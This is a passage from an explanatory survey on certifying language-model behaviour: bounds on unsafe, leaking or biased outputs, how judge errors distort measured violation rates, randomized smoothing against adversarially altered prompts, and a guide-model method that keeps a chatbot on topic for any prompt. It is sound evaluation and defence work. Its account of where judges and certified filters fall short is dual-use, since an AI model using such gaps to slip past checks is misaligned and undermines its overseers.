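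Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, on artificial driving scenes. For right turns in the rain, they found with high confidence that the model gives a safe and correct response at most 10% of the time. This bound applies to the scenes their program generates, which may differ from real roads.

In a privacy analysis that combined Lumos with BEAVER, Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. Wadhwa and colleagues found a lower bound of 45% for a Qwen3 model of the same size. Both can be correct because the rate depends on the prompts, the exact version of the model and the definition of a leak.

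### Counterfactual bias

In a 2024 paper, Isha Chaudhary and others describe how the same approach can certify counterfactual fairness, the language-model version of individual fairness. They add random text to prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as men or women, and a judge compares the responses. Repeating this with fresh random text gives an interval for the probability that the responses are unbiased. The guarantee covers only the chosen prompts and the distribution of the added text.

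The comparison is harder to interpret than it was for income classifiers, which always give the same output for the same input. A language model can give two different responses to the same prompt. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that tests with pairs of prompts assume the changed attribute caused every difference, although models also react to harmless rewording. It therefore uses paraphrases as a baseline. If responses differ for 12% of the pairs that change a person's sex and for 10% of the pairs that only rephrase the prompt, sex may have very little effect.

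### What the judge adds to the rate

Every guarantee in this section that involves a judge is about the judge's labels. Suppose a judge catches a share s of the bad responses and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. If the true violation rate is p, the measured rate is

s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 0.1% of responses are violations (p), and the judge flags 90% of violations (s) and 1% of harmless responses (f). The measured rate is then about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flagged responses are harmless. A tighter interval or a bound that holds with certainty wouldn't correct this, because it would only make the estimate of the 1.1% more precise. The judge's errors distort the rate proportionally less when violations are common. If p is 50%, the same judge gives a measured rate of 45.5%.

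The problem is therefore worst for rare violations. If the judge wrongly flags one response in a million, a measured rate of 10⁻⁷ could consist entirely of false alarms. A search for flagged responses will also find the judge's mistakes, so people should read the responses used to compute a small lower bound before relying on it.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested one source of error, the cut-off above which their toxicity classifier counts a text as toxic. In a separate run with 318 prompts, raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the number of risky prompts for Gemma-3-12B from 251 to 242. The number changed little, but this doesn't show whether people would agree with the classifier. An auditor could estimate s and f by having people label a random sample of responses, and use these estimates to correct the rate.

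### Guarantees against any prompt

A violation rate measured over a prompt distribution doesn't protect against someone who chooses prompts outside it. To address this, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models (2025)* adapts randomized smoothing to detect harmful prompts even after an attacker has altered them. It used a million samples for each of 50 prompts, and the full set of tests took about two weeks on eight GPUs. Each prompt's result holds with 99% confidence, so the guaranteed confidence that all 50 are correct is only 50%.

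*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that holds for every possible prompt, but only for a modified system. The aim is to keep a chatbot with a narrow purpose, such as health advice, on topic. The method adds a small guide model G to the main model L and trains G only on texts about that topic. G never sees the user's prompt, so an attacker can't influence it.

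The system draws a response y with N tokens from the main model and accepts it only if

L(y given the prompt) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where k is a number the developer chooses. If it rejects the response, it draws another, and after T rejections it declines to answer. An accepted response can't have a probability above the right-hand side on any one draw, and there are at most T draws. The system therefore returns y with a probability of at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y), whatever the prompt.

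With k = 2 and T = 1, the main model can give each token up to four times the guide's probability on average. If an off-topic response has ten tokens and the guide gives each a probability of 1%, the bound is 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. If the main model gives each token 10%, the system always rejects this response. But the system may also reject good answers that the guide gives a low probability.

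The guarantee needs no judge and no prompt distribution, but it bounds the probability of each response separately rather than of all off-topic responses together. Emde and colleagues suggest that a system with ten requests a second needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹ to keep forbidden responses to one a year. That is enough for a single forbidden response, but 1,000 of them, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, have a total probability of one in a million, and the system could produce one about every 28 hours. An off-topic answer can be worded in far more than 1,000 ways, and Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds for all of them is impractical.
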